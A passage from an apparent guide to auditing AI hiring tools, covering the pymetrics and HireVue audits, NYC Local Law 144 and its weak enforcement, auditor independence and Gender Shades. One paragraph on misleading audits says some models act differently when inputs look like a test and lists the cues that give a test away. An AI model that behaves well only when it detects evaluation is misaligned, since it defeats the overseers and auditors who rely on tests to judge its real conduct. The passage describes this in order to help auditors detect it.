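| Do the models use demographic data as an input? | Checked the code and training data | No, and they use no obvious substitutes such as postcodes |
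| Could a client's data get a biased model past the check? | Fed the software manipulated data about the client's staff | Every attempt failed, because the software either produced a fair model or stopped |
| Could a careless or dishonest employee release a biased model? | Examined the release procedure | The software would allow it, but a second data scientist reviews each model and a checklist of over 100 questions |
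| Could the way pymetrics prepares data distort the check? | Filled in missing game results by other methods and repeated the check | Some groups had more missing data than others, but the model still passed at the cut-offs pymetrics used |

The company gave the team its source code, its internal manuals and a day with its staff. It also supplied eight notebooks, the working files in which its data scientists build models. One was a blank template and seven came from completed projects. Pymetrics had picked five of these at random and a sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the fairness test. The seventh came with its data, and the auditors spent most of their time on it. They also watched a data scientist train and release a model, to confirm that the code they had read was the code in use.

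Wilson and colleagues call this a cooperative audit. Cooperation lets auditors examine more, but the company can also prepare for the tests. The team therefore kept its test methods secret, even when it needed the company's technical help to run the code.

Pymetrics paid the university rather than the individual auditors, and paid in full before it saw any findings. The team could publish whatever it found after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem, but could not disclose confidential code, data or manuals. The auditors' public page, *Algorithm Audits*, includes the contract, the budget and the lead auditor's promise not to work for a competitor.

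Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, "subject to the qualifications and limitations" they listed, which were substantial. The team had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or test combined groups such as Black women. Pymetrics was interested in testing these groups, but choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard that US regulators do not recognise could have exposed it to a legal dispute. The auditors also did not examine whether the games predict job performance, which they considered beyond their abilities as computer scientists. The pass therefore meant only that the company's fairness check worked as described, for the standard product at that time.

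The passing result relied partly on what pymetrics told the auditors. The bias group consisted of past players who had chosen to state their sex and ethnicity, and who might not resemble the applicants for a particular job. Wilson and colleagues were partly reassured because pymetrics said that it retested models on real applicants and withdrew any that failed. But the team had not checked this retesting, because it was outside the scope of the audit.

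### What critics said, and what happened later

Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* judges the pymetrics audit much more thorough than the HireVue one, but notes that the auditors published no bias statistics for the finished models. Readers therefore know that the models passed, but not whether a typical impact ratio was 0.81 or 0.99. Brookings also recommends that auditors not generally assume good faith, an assumption Wilson and colleagues say they made.

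Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics. According to the paper, the company's staff did not alter the methods or results. The audit team's final report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, had no pymetrics co-authors and reached the same conclusion. However, at the company's request, the auditors removed a section of the report on how pymetrics trains its models.

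Brookings considers it relevant that academics with other income did the more thorough audit, while a firm that depends on clients did the more limited one. The worry is reasonable, but two audits are too few to show that funding caused the difference.

Ryan Carrier, who runs the audit certification body ForHumanity, told HR Brew (2022) that, without common standards, neither the HireVue report nor the pymetrics report counts as an audit. His objection is more convincing for HireVue, because the pymetrics team at least compared its evidence with a definite criterion, as ISO's definition of an audit requires.

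Kun presents the pymetrics audit as a good example of accountability, although he notes that the auditors reached their judgement without a stage of debate with the company. His assessment is generous, because the company helped set the scope, the only sanction was publication, and rejected applicants had no part in the process.

In 2026 a Stanford-led team published an analysis of outcomes for 3.4 million real applicants, who had submitted 4 million applications, according to HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. Pymetrics's own analysis had pooled all employers and positions and found no disparity large enough to raise legal concerns. The researchers analysed 1,746 positions separately, and Fortune (2026) reports that 10.62 per cent of them, or about 185, showed adverse impact on Black applicants.

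Pooling data across jobs can hide such results. Suppose that 50 of 100 Black applicants and 80 of 100 white applicants pass for one job, and the numbers are reversed for another. Across both jobs, 130 of 200 people in each group pass, which gives an impact ratio of 1, even though the ratio for Black applicants to the first job is only 0.63.

The 2020 auditors tested the pre-release check, not the outcomes for applicants, so the Stanford result does not show that they made a mistake. But it does show how much their exclusions mattered, because an employer that took the pass as evidence about its own applicants would have been relying on retesting that nobody had audited.

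### What each kind of access reveals

An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to a system and read its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's internals, but in practice auditors often need the surrounding code and training data too. Documents and staff are a separate source of evidence. An auditor of the retailer's hiring tool would use each of these to answer different questions.

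| Access | What it could reveal | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Lower scores for a matched applicant who stammers | The cause, and how the tool treats cases nobody tried |
| Code, data and model internals | Whether the model receives an applicant's sex, and whether every version goes through a fairness check | Whether recruiters follow the instructions |
| Documents and staff | Who chose the cut-off, and whether managers ignored a warning | Whether the tool behaves as the documents describe |

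The pymetrics audit shows why auditors need to combine different kinds of evidence. The team could not have confirmed from outputs alone that the training data left out ethnicity. If it had only read the code, it would have learned that an employee could upload an unchecked model, but not that a colleague had to review the work first.

Reading code is less informative when the system is a large language model, because its behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights that nobody can read like instructions. An auditor with access to the weights can still calculate which changes to an input would alter a score most, which finds failures faster than guessing. The auditor can also retrain a copy slightly to see whether behaviour the developer suppressed comes back. Pymetrics used much simpler models, with 64 features in the code the team examined.

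ORCAA's audit of HireVue relied on documents and conversations. HireVue's chief data scientist told The Markup (*Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, 2021) that the company had not limited ORCAA's access, and that ORCAA had chosen to focus on how the algorithm affected people. ORCAA interviewed job candidates as well as staff and customers, which the pymetrics team did not report doing. But it did not analyse HireVue's data independently, so it could not confirm the company's figures.

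For an audit inside a company, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, sort the evidence into four types:

- **Structural:** policies and organisation charts.
- **Procedural:** internal reports and the design of controls.
- **Operational:** interviews, incident records and the results of internal tests.
- **Technical:** code, logs, monitoring systems and model evaluations.

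Technical evidence supports firmer conclusions, but sharing it increases the risk of a leak. To address this, Pymetrics had the auditors work on a virtual computer it provided. This protects the company's secrets, but auditors should make sure the company can't use the virtual computer to watch their tests.

### How much confidence an audit justifies

Two auditors can report a pass after seeing very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference clear.

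| Level | What auditors work from | What they can speak to | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information that the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best current practice, and the recommended baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, with less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in one system | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
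| AAL-3 | Deeper evidence, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | The company's systems, processes and risks, with greater confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to test for deception by the company | The same, with significant deception ruled out | Not yet feasible |

The levels cover safety and security risks such as cyberattacks, stolen models, harmful errors and addiction to AI, so the scheme would need to be adapted to cover discrimination in hiring. Its central question, how much the auditor had to take on trust, applies well to hiring too. The pymetrics team saw more code than most outsiders do, but because it assumed good faith, it could not have ruled out deception. Even an audit that ruled out deception would not show that the standard it used was a good one.

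Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own metrics instead of only confirming the company's, and to let the company correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. Auditors should state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding should lapse when those conditions change. For the retailer's tool, a new model version, a different cut-off or a new type of job could each invalidate a result.

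### Auditing the whole chain

Faults can also arise where one piece of software passes its output to another. Suppose the retailer's tool turns each video into text before a language model scores it. If the transcription drops words when an applicant stammers, the language model will score a garbled answer. An auditor who tests the scoring only on accurate transcripts will miss this fault.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* searched 4,259 documents for audits that deal with such connections and found 58 that were relevant. It distinguishes connections between the parts of one system, between a system and the setting where people use it, and between separate AI systems. At the retailer, these would be the step from transcript to score, the way recruiters use the scores, and the vendor's reliance on another company's language model.

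The audits in the review often did not go this far. Some measured only a model's accuracy and presented it as the performance of the whole system. Only 29.3 per cent of the documents covered general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems. Companies that supply models rarely worked with the companies that build on them. Limited access was a common obstacle. In an ethics audit of the drug company AstraZeneca, reliance on outside suppliers limited what the company and its auditors could examine.

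Fewer than 5 per cent of the documents referred to an established standard, which makes their verdicts hard to compare. The review drew mainly on academic databases, so it may miss better work by commercial auditors. Still, the auditor should test complete cases, from the applicant's video to the recruiter's decision, and the retailer's contract should oblige the vendor to help.

### A permanent internal audit team

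A single audit also leaves a company unchecked until the next one. Gomez and colleagues suggest that leading AI developers set up a permanent internal audit function, as banks and listed companies already do. Its head would report to the board, not to the managers whose work the team examines. The team could consist entirely of employees, come from an outside firm, or combine an internal head with outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues favour the mixed arrangement for its flexibility, which lets the company limit the most sensitive material to a few people and still gain some outside credibility.

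They also recommend different schedules for different subjects. Findings about a model go out of date fastest because models and the ways of misusing them keep changing, while decision-making procedures change slowly. A vendor of hiring tools could do the same on a smaller scale by testing its model before every release and reviewing once a year who has the authority to stop a release.

Internal auditors can examine a system before it harms anyone. However, Raji and colleagues acknowledge that these auditors share an interest with the company they examine, and warn that internal audits can turn into reputation management. Reporting to the board gives auditors some protection from managers, but it doesn't help rejected applicants, who may never learn that an audit took place.

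### How a clean audit can mislead

The easiest way for a company to get a good audit result is to narrow the scope. A HireVue press release quoted its auditor, ORCAA, as saying that the company's predictions "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The audit had covered one hiring test for early-career candidates. HireVue replied that the press release stated this limit and that the test was representative, but Brookings notes that ORCAA did not evaluate the types of model most likely to be biased. An auditor can reduce the problem by sampling every type of model the company sells. The contract should also require the company to state what the audit excluded whenever it quotes the verdict.

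Choosing the metric or model version after seeing the results is harder to detect. Suppose an unfair model has a 20 per cent chance of passing a test by luck. If a vendor trains ten such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 89 per cent, and the vendor can submit that one. The auditor should fix the metrics in writing beforehand, ask for a log of every version tested, and check the final version on data not used to choose it. Pymetrics used the same bias group to search for fair combinations of features and to run the final check. The group's size limits the risk of a lucky pass, but a separate group would have provided a stronger test.

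Test data can make a system look better than it is if the people in the data differ from those who will use the system. For example, a speech-scoring tool tested on professional actors may fail with nervous teenagers recording in noisy bedrooms. The auditor should choose the sample instead of accepting the company's, compare it with real applicants, and repeat the test after launch for each job that has enough applicants.

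A company's simple explanation of how a complex model makes decisions can leave out an unfair rule. Suppose a tool rejects every applicant who has taken a career break, and these applicants make up 3 per cent of the total. An explanation that mentions only skills and experience could still match 97 per cent of the tool's decisions. To find the missing rule, the auditor can examine the cases where the explanation does not match the tool's decision. A matched-case test that varies only the career break would also expose the rule.

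Finally, some models behave differently when the input looks like a test. Obvious signs of a test include invented names, unusually tidy questions and a long series of nearly identical requests. Keeping the test plan secret, as the pymetrics auditors did, stops staff from preparing but doesn't prevent a model from responding to these signs. The auditor can mix test cases into ordinary traffic, base them on real applications with the personal details removed, and compare the results with past decisions on similar cases. If the model behaves differently in the test, the auditor should trust the records from normal use.

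### What experts may overlook

Experts can obtain evidence that applicants will never see, and they know how to interpret it. Auditors read pymetrics' code and release procedure and found that its back-end software did not repeat the fairness check before releasing a model. No number of complaints from applicants would have revealed this.

But, like Twitter's developers, experts tend to test for the harms they already have in mind. The pymetrics team checked seven demographic categories because US regulators define them, and disability was not one of the seven. The games had adjustments for colour-blindness and dyslexia, but none of the five questions covered whether the adjustments worked. Someone who had a tremor or had never played a computer game might quickly have raised a different problem.

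Raji and colleagues recommend including independent specialists and people from marginalised groups in the ethical review at the start of an audit. They should be involved this early because the list of possible failures determines what the auditors test later. Affected people who are consulted only about a draft report can object to its conclusions but can no longer add a test. Affected people should also help the auditors rank the risks. For example, an applicant who lost an interview because a camera froze would not rate that as a minor fault, as an engineer might.

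For the retailer's tool, the audit team would need an engineer who can examine the model, an occupational psychologist who can judge whether the scores are relevant to shop work, and several recent applicants, including some who stammer. The applicants, who don't need to read code, can describe what happened when the tool cut them off, and the engineer can then find out why.

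## Auditor independence and laws that require audits

An engineer, a psychologist and several applicants would make a good audit team for the retailer's tool, but the company being audited usually chooses, briefs and pays its auditors. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) reports that the organisations being audited pay for most third-party audits of algorithms. An auditor who reports too many faults may lose the next contract to one who reports fewer.

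### An experiment with pollution auditors

Some of the best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from audits of industrial pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The safeguards looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and recertification every two years, and could audit a factory for at most three years in a row. They could lose their certification for submitting an inaccurate report.

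For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) had an independent agency repeat some of the auditors' pollution readings. They found that 29 per cent of audits had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. Factories often paid less for an audit than the readings would have cost to take, so some auditors probably never took them.

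The researchers then randomly moved about half of 473 factories to a new system with four changes:

- The scheme assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee that covered the cost of the work.
- An independent agency rechecked a random 20 per cent of readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

False passes fell by 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly when the factory wasn't paying them. The factories, especially the dirtiest ones, also cut their pollution. In January 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment and rechecking, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study.

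All four changes were made at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The method also depends on a measurement that a second person can repeat. An outsider could recalculate the retailer's impact ratios from the original records, but two honest auditors might disagree about whether the tool treats applicants with respect.

### Comparing the remedies

Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest, and regulators have tried several ways to reduce it. The table combines the regulators' experience, much of it described by Duflo and colleagues, with the results from Gujarat.

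| Remedy | Experience elsewhere | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | In 2003 US regulators adopted rules on disclosing other work that auditors do for a client | Readers learn about the conflict, but the auditor still wants the next contract |
| Rotation | Three former heads of the US financial regulator supported compulsory rotation of auditors, but Congress did not adopt it. Gujarat had a three-year limit | The next auditor also depends on clients |
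| Limits on fees and services | The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricts what else auditors can sell to a client | The client still chooses the auditor, and a fee can also be too low to pay for proper work |
| Central or public funding | In Gujarat, it was part of the package that cut false passes | Somebody has to run the fund and set fair fees |
| Licensing | A US oversight body decides who may audit public companies, and can investigate and fine them | A licence shows that auditors are qualified, but Gujarat's qualified auditors still misreported |
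| Liability | Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal | The threat of ruin deters auditors only if they expect somebody to catch them |

Research on credit ratings also suggests that who pays an agency can affect its ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

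The evidence therefore favours a system in which companies neither choose nor directly pay their auditors, and some of the auditors' work is rechecked. A city could charge a fixed fee to every employer that uses a hiring tool, assign the auditors itself and have someone else recalculate a fifth of the results. Disclosure and rotation are cheaper, but there is little reason to expect either to be enough alone.

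### When the auditor uses the same AI

Auditors increasingly use AI to do part of their work, which creates a conflict that has nothing to do with money. If the auditor's model comes from the same family as the auditee's, the two may have the same blind spots. Ghanem and Al-Bander express this with a formula. Let *a* and *b* be the chances that the auditee's system and the auditor's model miss a fault, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses:

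Chance that both miss = *ab* + ρ√[*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)]

If the auditor's model and another model each miss 20 per cent of faults, and their errors are independent, 4 per cent of faults are missed by both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, this rises to 12 per cent, and with a correlation of 1 the auditor's model adds nothing. Correlated errors also limit the benefit of using more models. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes.

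One proposal is to grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the auditee, and how hard the evidence would be to falsify. The lowest grade becomes the overall grade. Suppose a vendor sold an AI agent that rejects applicants by itself, and paid an outside firm to audit it. If the firm used the same model as the agent and relied on logs the vendor controlled, the audit would get 2 for control, 0 for technology and 1 for evidence, so 0 overall.

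The single grade is a useful warning, but readers also need the three separate grades to know what to fix. Here the firm could use a different model or have a person repeat the most important checks, but neither would solve the problem that the vendor pays the firm.

### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, publish a summary on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

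The law leaves a great deal to employers and auditors.

| Question | Answer under Local Law 144 |
|---|---|
| Who decides whether a tool is covered? | In practice, the employer |
| Who has to arrange the audit? | The employer, even if a vendor built the tool and holds the data |
| Who counts as independent? | An expert with no financial stake in the company or the result, though the employer can choose and pay the auditor |
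| Which groups does the audit leave out? | Groups defined by age or disability, among others |
| What result counts as a fail? | None |
| What must the employer do about a bad result? | Publish it |
| Where can the public find all the audits? | Nowhere, because the city keeps no central collection |

The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same tool, and only one would need an audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) adds that the law does not specify how auditors should get access to the algorithm, or whether they should examine only the tool or the whole hiring process.

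The required calculation can also miss discrimination. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 16 men and 4 women, the ratio at the real cut-off is 0.25.

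DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) refers to candidates' right to opt out by requesting another selection process or an accommodation. But *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that an employer has to provide an alternative only if another law requires it, for example for a disabled applicant. Otherwise, a candidate who objects to the tool may have to apply elsewhere.

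### Few employers published an audit

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits as a job applicant might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and job pages. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used a covered tool, and others may have sent their notices by email. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

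Only nine of 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the limit under the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would break that rule. Several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it.

The law gives employers a financial reason to hide bad results. At $1,500 a day, the fine for one violation is at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. Before the study began, one employer had removed a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers hide bad results.

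The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results may not apply to shops or warehouses. It also covers only the law's first few months.

### What the published audits contained

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, including audits for about 2 per cent of the 500 largest US companies. The law requires a new audit every year, but they could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

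In this collection, 53 per cent of audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This can be consistent with the earlier finding of nine low ratios in 386 (2.3 per cent), because each audit contains many ratios. If each ratio independently had a 2.3 per cent chance of being low, an audit with 30 ratios would have about a 50 per cent chance of containing at least one.

The data were often too incomplete to support a firm conclusion either way. In 83 per cent of audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and sometimes for most of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 per cent of ratios could be below 0.8 in the extreme case where all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question. Under the more realistic assumption that these applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28 per cent.

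The law allows test data in place of real applicants' data when an employer has too few records, and 16 per cent of reports used it. One auditor generated the scores with a random number function, and another's test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate, so neither audit shows how the tool treats people. An employer may also rely on data that a vendor has pooled from many customers, so readers often can't tell how much of it came from the employer that published the audit.

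Companies still made confident claims. One vendor said its audit had ensured its screening features were free from "any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gave tools a "pass" although the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### How the city enforced the law

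The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by waiting for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

State auditors tested the complaints process by calling the city's 311 helpline. Three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells audits under the law and would gain from stricter enforcement.

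The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some of which concerned whether a company's auditor was independent. One company could account for several violations, and the department has not fully investigated them, so the count does not show that 17 companies broke the law. Still, a few borderline cases cannot explain so large a difference. The department had not followed its own procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

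The 32 companies came from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the review covered only employers that had published something.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It refused to investigate why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to commit to fully investigating those the state had identified. Wright and colleagues had written that the law did not allow the department to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that it does allow this, so the department's passive approach seems to be at least partly a choice.

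### Other audit laws in December 2026

Newer laws mention independent audits more often, but most would not help someone whom a hiring tool has treated unfairly.

Illinois passed the strictest of these laws, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), in July 2026. It makes Illinois the first state to require yearly third-party audits of the largest AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The main duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). These developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and an auditor checks whether they comply with the law.

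Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the state's frontier AI law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later, in 2028. Cooley gives only the 2028 date.

The Illinois law closely follows the definitions and structure of earlier laws in California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Brundage and colleagues judge that those two laws fully cover information security and partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, but leave out wider social effects. An auditor applying such a law could therefore approve a developer whose model gives women lower scores. The Illinois law stops local governments from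 regulating AI, which could prevent Chicago from copying New York City's rules.

California's two laws concern those who assess AI. Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, says it creates a voluntary system of "independent verification organizations" that assess AI models and systems. The law takes effect on 1 January. CIO Dive reports that at the same time Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

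A March 2026 draft of AB 1405 banned conflicts of interest and let people report misconduct by auditors, according to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*. An earlier analysis by the California Legislature defined a "covered audit" as one that another state law requires. If the final law keeps that definition, the register will regulate audits required by other state laws but will not create any new audit requirements.

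Virginia has only ordered a study. HB 797 directs a state commission to consider a system of verification organisations that would check whether AI meets standards for preventing injury and property damage, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026). If the commission recommends such a system, it must also consider licensing. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*, a companion act, requires the report by 1 November 2026.

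The European Union's AI Act covers discrimination more directly. It classifies hiring tools as high-risk and aims to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety. But vendors normally assess their own hiring tools against the requirements, which is a first-party check. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for hiring tools until December 2027 at the latest, and the EU has since amended the Act. The amended text gives the current deadlines for employers, and older guides may be wrong.

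| Law | Does it require an outside audit? | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yes, of hiring and promotion tools | Discrimination by race and sex |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028, of the largest AI developers | Catastrophic risk |
| California SB 813 | No, the system is voluntary | Procedure for assessing AI safety |
| California AB 1405 | No, it registers auditors | Procedure and auditors' conduct |
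| Virginia HB 797 | No, it orders a study | Injury and property damage |
| EU AI Act | Not usually for hiring tools | Health, safety and fundamental rights, including discrimination |

### Whether a competent profession will form

Supporters expect these laws to create a profession like financial auditing. The legislator who introduced AB 1405 makes this comparison and argues that independent audits can identify risks and build public trust. Fathom (2026), which promotes verification organisations, describes them as expert-led and welcomed Virginia's study as a first step. Cooley thinks the Illinois law may start a new phase of regulation in which outsiders verify what companies disclose.

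Critics, including the US civil liberties group the Center for Democracy and Technology, warn that weak audit schemes may protect companies more than people. A company can use a narrow audit to reassure customers and regulators while its system continues to cause harm, a risk that Gerchick and colleagues call "audit washing". The risk would be greater if a law let companies use a passed audit as a defence in court. Employers in New York have no such protection under federal law, which is one reason they may avoid publishing audit results. Legislators who offered this protection to encourage publication would have to make sure that the audit was demanding enough to justify it.

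New York's experience supports the critics, at least for laws that set no pass mark and are barely enforced. Supporters can reply that New York's law was a first attempt and that California's register fills one of its gaps by setting standards for auditors. But Gujarat's auditors were already certified and had relevant degrees, and competent auditors can still tell clients what they want to hear. A register will probably do little unless somebody also rechecks the auditors' work or changes who pays for it.

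The shortage of qualified auditors makes independence harder. Just three firms (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI) produced 56 per cent of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. A regulator that assigned auditors at random would have few to choose from, and some might already have advised the company. Audits are also slow. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even their lowest level of assurance takes a few weeks to a few months for one advanced system, and the next level at least several months. They suggest that a lead auditor hire subcontractors with different skills, which would help because few firms have experts in all of security, statistics and company governance. Each subcontractor would need its own check for conflicts of interest.

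Common standards are still developing. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* counted more than 28 approaches to auditing, aimed at 33 qualities. One of the more established standards, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for bodies that certify how organisations manage AI, including rules on impartiality. A certificate can show that the vendor has a sound process for finding and correcting unfairness, but not that the retailer's tool gives fair scores. The vendor also still chooses and pays the certifier.

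## Reporting findings so that someone has to act

An honest auditor with no ties to the vendor can still write a report that nobody acts on. If the finding is only that "the chatbot may disadvantage some applicants", the welfare office won't know what to repair, who should repair it or by when.

### What a finding should contain

Suppose testers check the benefits chatbot against the claim the office wrote for it. One of their findings, invented here, could look like this:

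| Part | Finding |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | The chatbot discourages eligible people in no more than 1 per cent of conversations, overall or in any listed group |
| Version and date | Version 3.2, with the instructions and documents in use on 10 March 2026. Tested 10 to 14 March |
| Method | 2,000 test conversations of up to ten messages. Two benefits advisers graded each transcript |
| Evidence | The chatbot discouraged 9 of 1,800 fluent writers (0.5 per cent) and 10 of 200 second-language writers (5 per cent). All 19 transcripts attached |
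| Uncertainty | The 95 per cent confidence interval for second-language writers is 2 to 9 per cent. Testers wrote the messages, so the rate among real applicants may differ |
| Who is harmed | Eligible people who write in a second language. About 400 of them use the chatbot each week, so it may discourage about 20 a week |
| Severity | High. Someone who gives up may lose months of rent support and never learn that she qualified |
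| Owner | Helen Marsh, head of online services, who can switch the chatbot off |
| Deadline | 20 March: send second-language writers to an adviser. 30 April: repair the chatbot and repeat the test. 5 May: report to the council's housing committee |

The office can't dismiss the result as bad luck, because even the lower end of the confidence interval is above the 1 per cent limit. Severity has its own line because a 5 per cent failure rate may sound minor to someone who has never depended on housing benefit. The owner needs enough authority to act. An engineer who can rewrite the chatbot's instructions but can't take it offline would have to persuade somebody else first.

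The housing committee is the forum in Bovens's sense because it can question Marsh and judge her answer. Before the test, the committee should decide what happens if she misses a deadline. For example, the chatbot could come off the website until it passes.

### What happened after *Gender Shades*

Some of the best evidence that publicity leads to repairs comes from tests of software that guesses whether a face is male or female. In May 2017 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three such products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++), on photographs of members of parliament, with a fairly even balance of men and women and of lighter and darker skin. *Gender Shades*, published in February 2018, named the companies and reported that error rates were highest for darker-skinned women.

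*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest error rates among the groups.

| Company | Named in 2018? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
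| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

All three named companies' systems improved most for darker-skinned women, the group that the study had highlighted. IBM and Microsoft referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions. The study therefore probably influenced the repairs.

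The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence. Nobody tested them in 2017, so they may have been improving at the same rate from a worse start. The researchers also picked the original three companies partly for their market share, not at random, and later added Amazon because police were using its software. *Gender Shades* did not name Kairos, but Kairos had responded publicly to it, so the study had some influence there too.

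Even if the study caused the repairs, the data can't show which part of it mattered. The named companies got a private warning, a publication date and newspaper coverage, and they knew their competitors were on the same list.

A better score on this test may not carry over to other uses of face analysis. NIST later examined 189 programs, many of which check whether two photographs show the same person. Their false positive rates were 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the program. Companies can also choose how to count errors. IBM counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99 per cent, and reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, compared with 16.97 per cent in the follow-up.

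### From private notice to publication

Buolamwini and Gebru borrowed a procedure from computer security called coordinated disclosure. Researchers document a fault, tell the company privately, give it a fixed time to respond, and then publish the fault and anything the company has done about it. They sent the paper, without company names, to IBM, Microsoft and Megvii on 19 December 2017, 52 days before *The New York Times* reported the results. IBM released a new version 66 days after the notice, and Microsoft and Megvii took about 190 days.

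Secrecy during the repair period makes more sense for a security flaw than for most unfair behaviour. Publishing a security flaw early tells attackers how to use it, but the benefits chatbot harms applicants without any attacker. At 20 people a week, it would discourage more than 250 during 90 days of secrecy. The office should therefore have days to stop the harm, for example by sending people to an adviser, and weeks to repair the cause.

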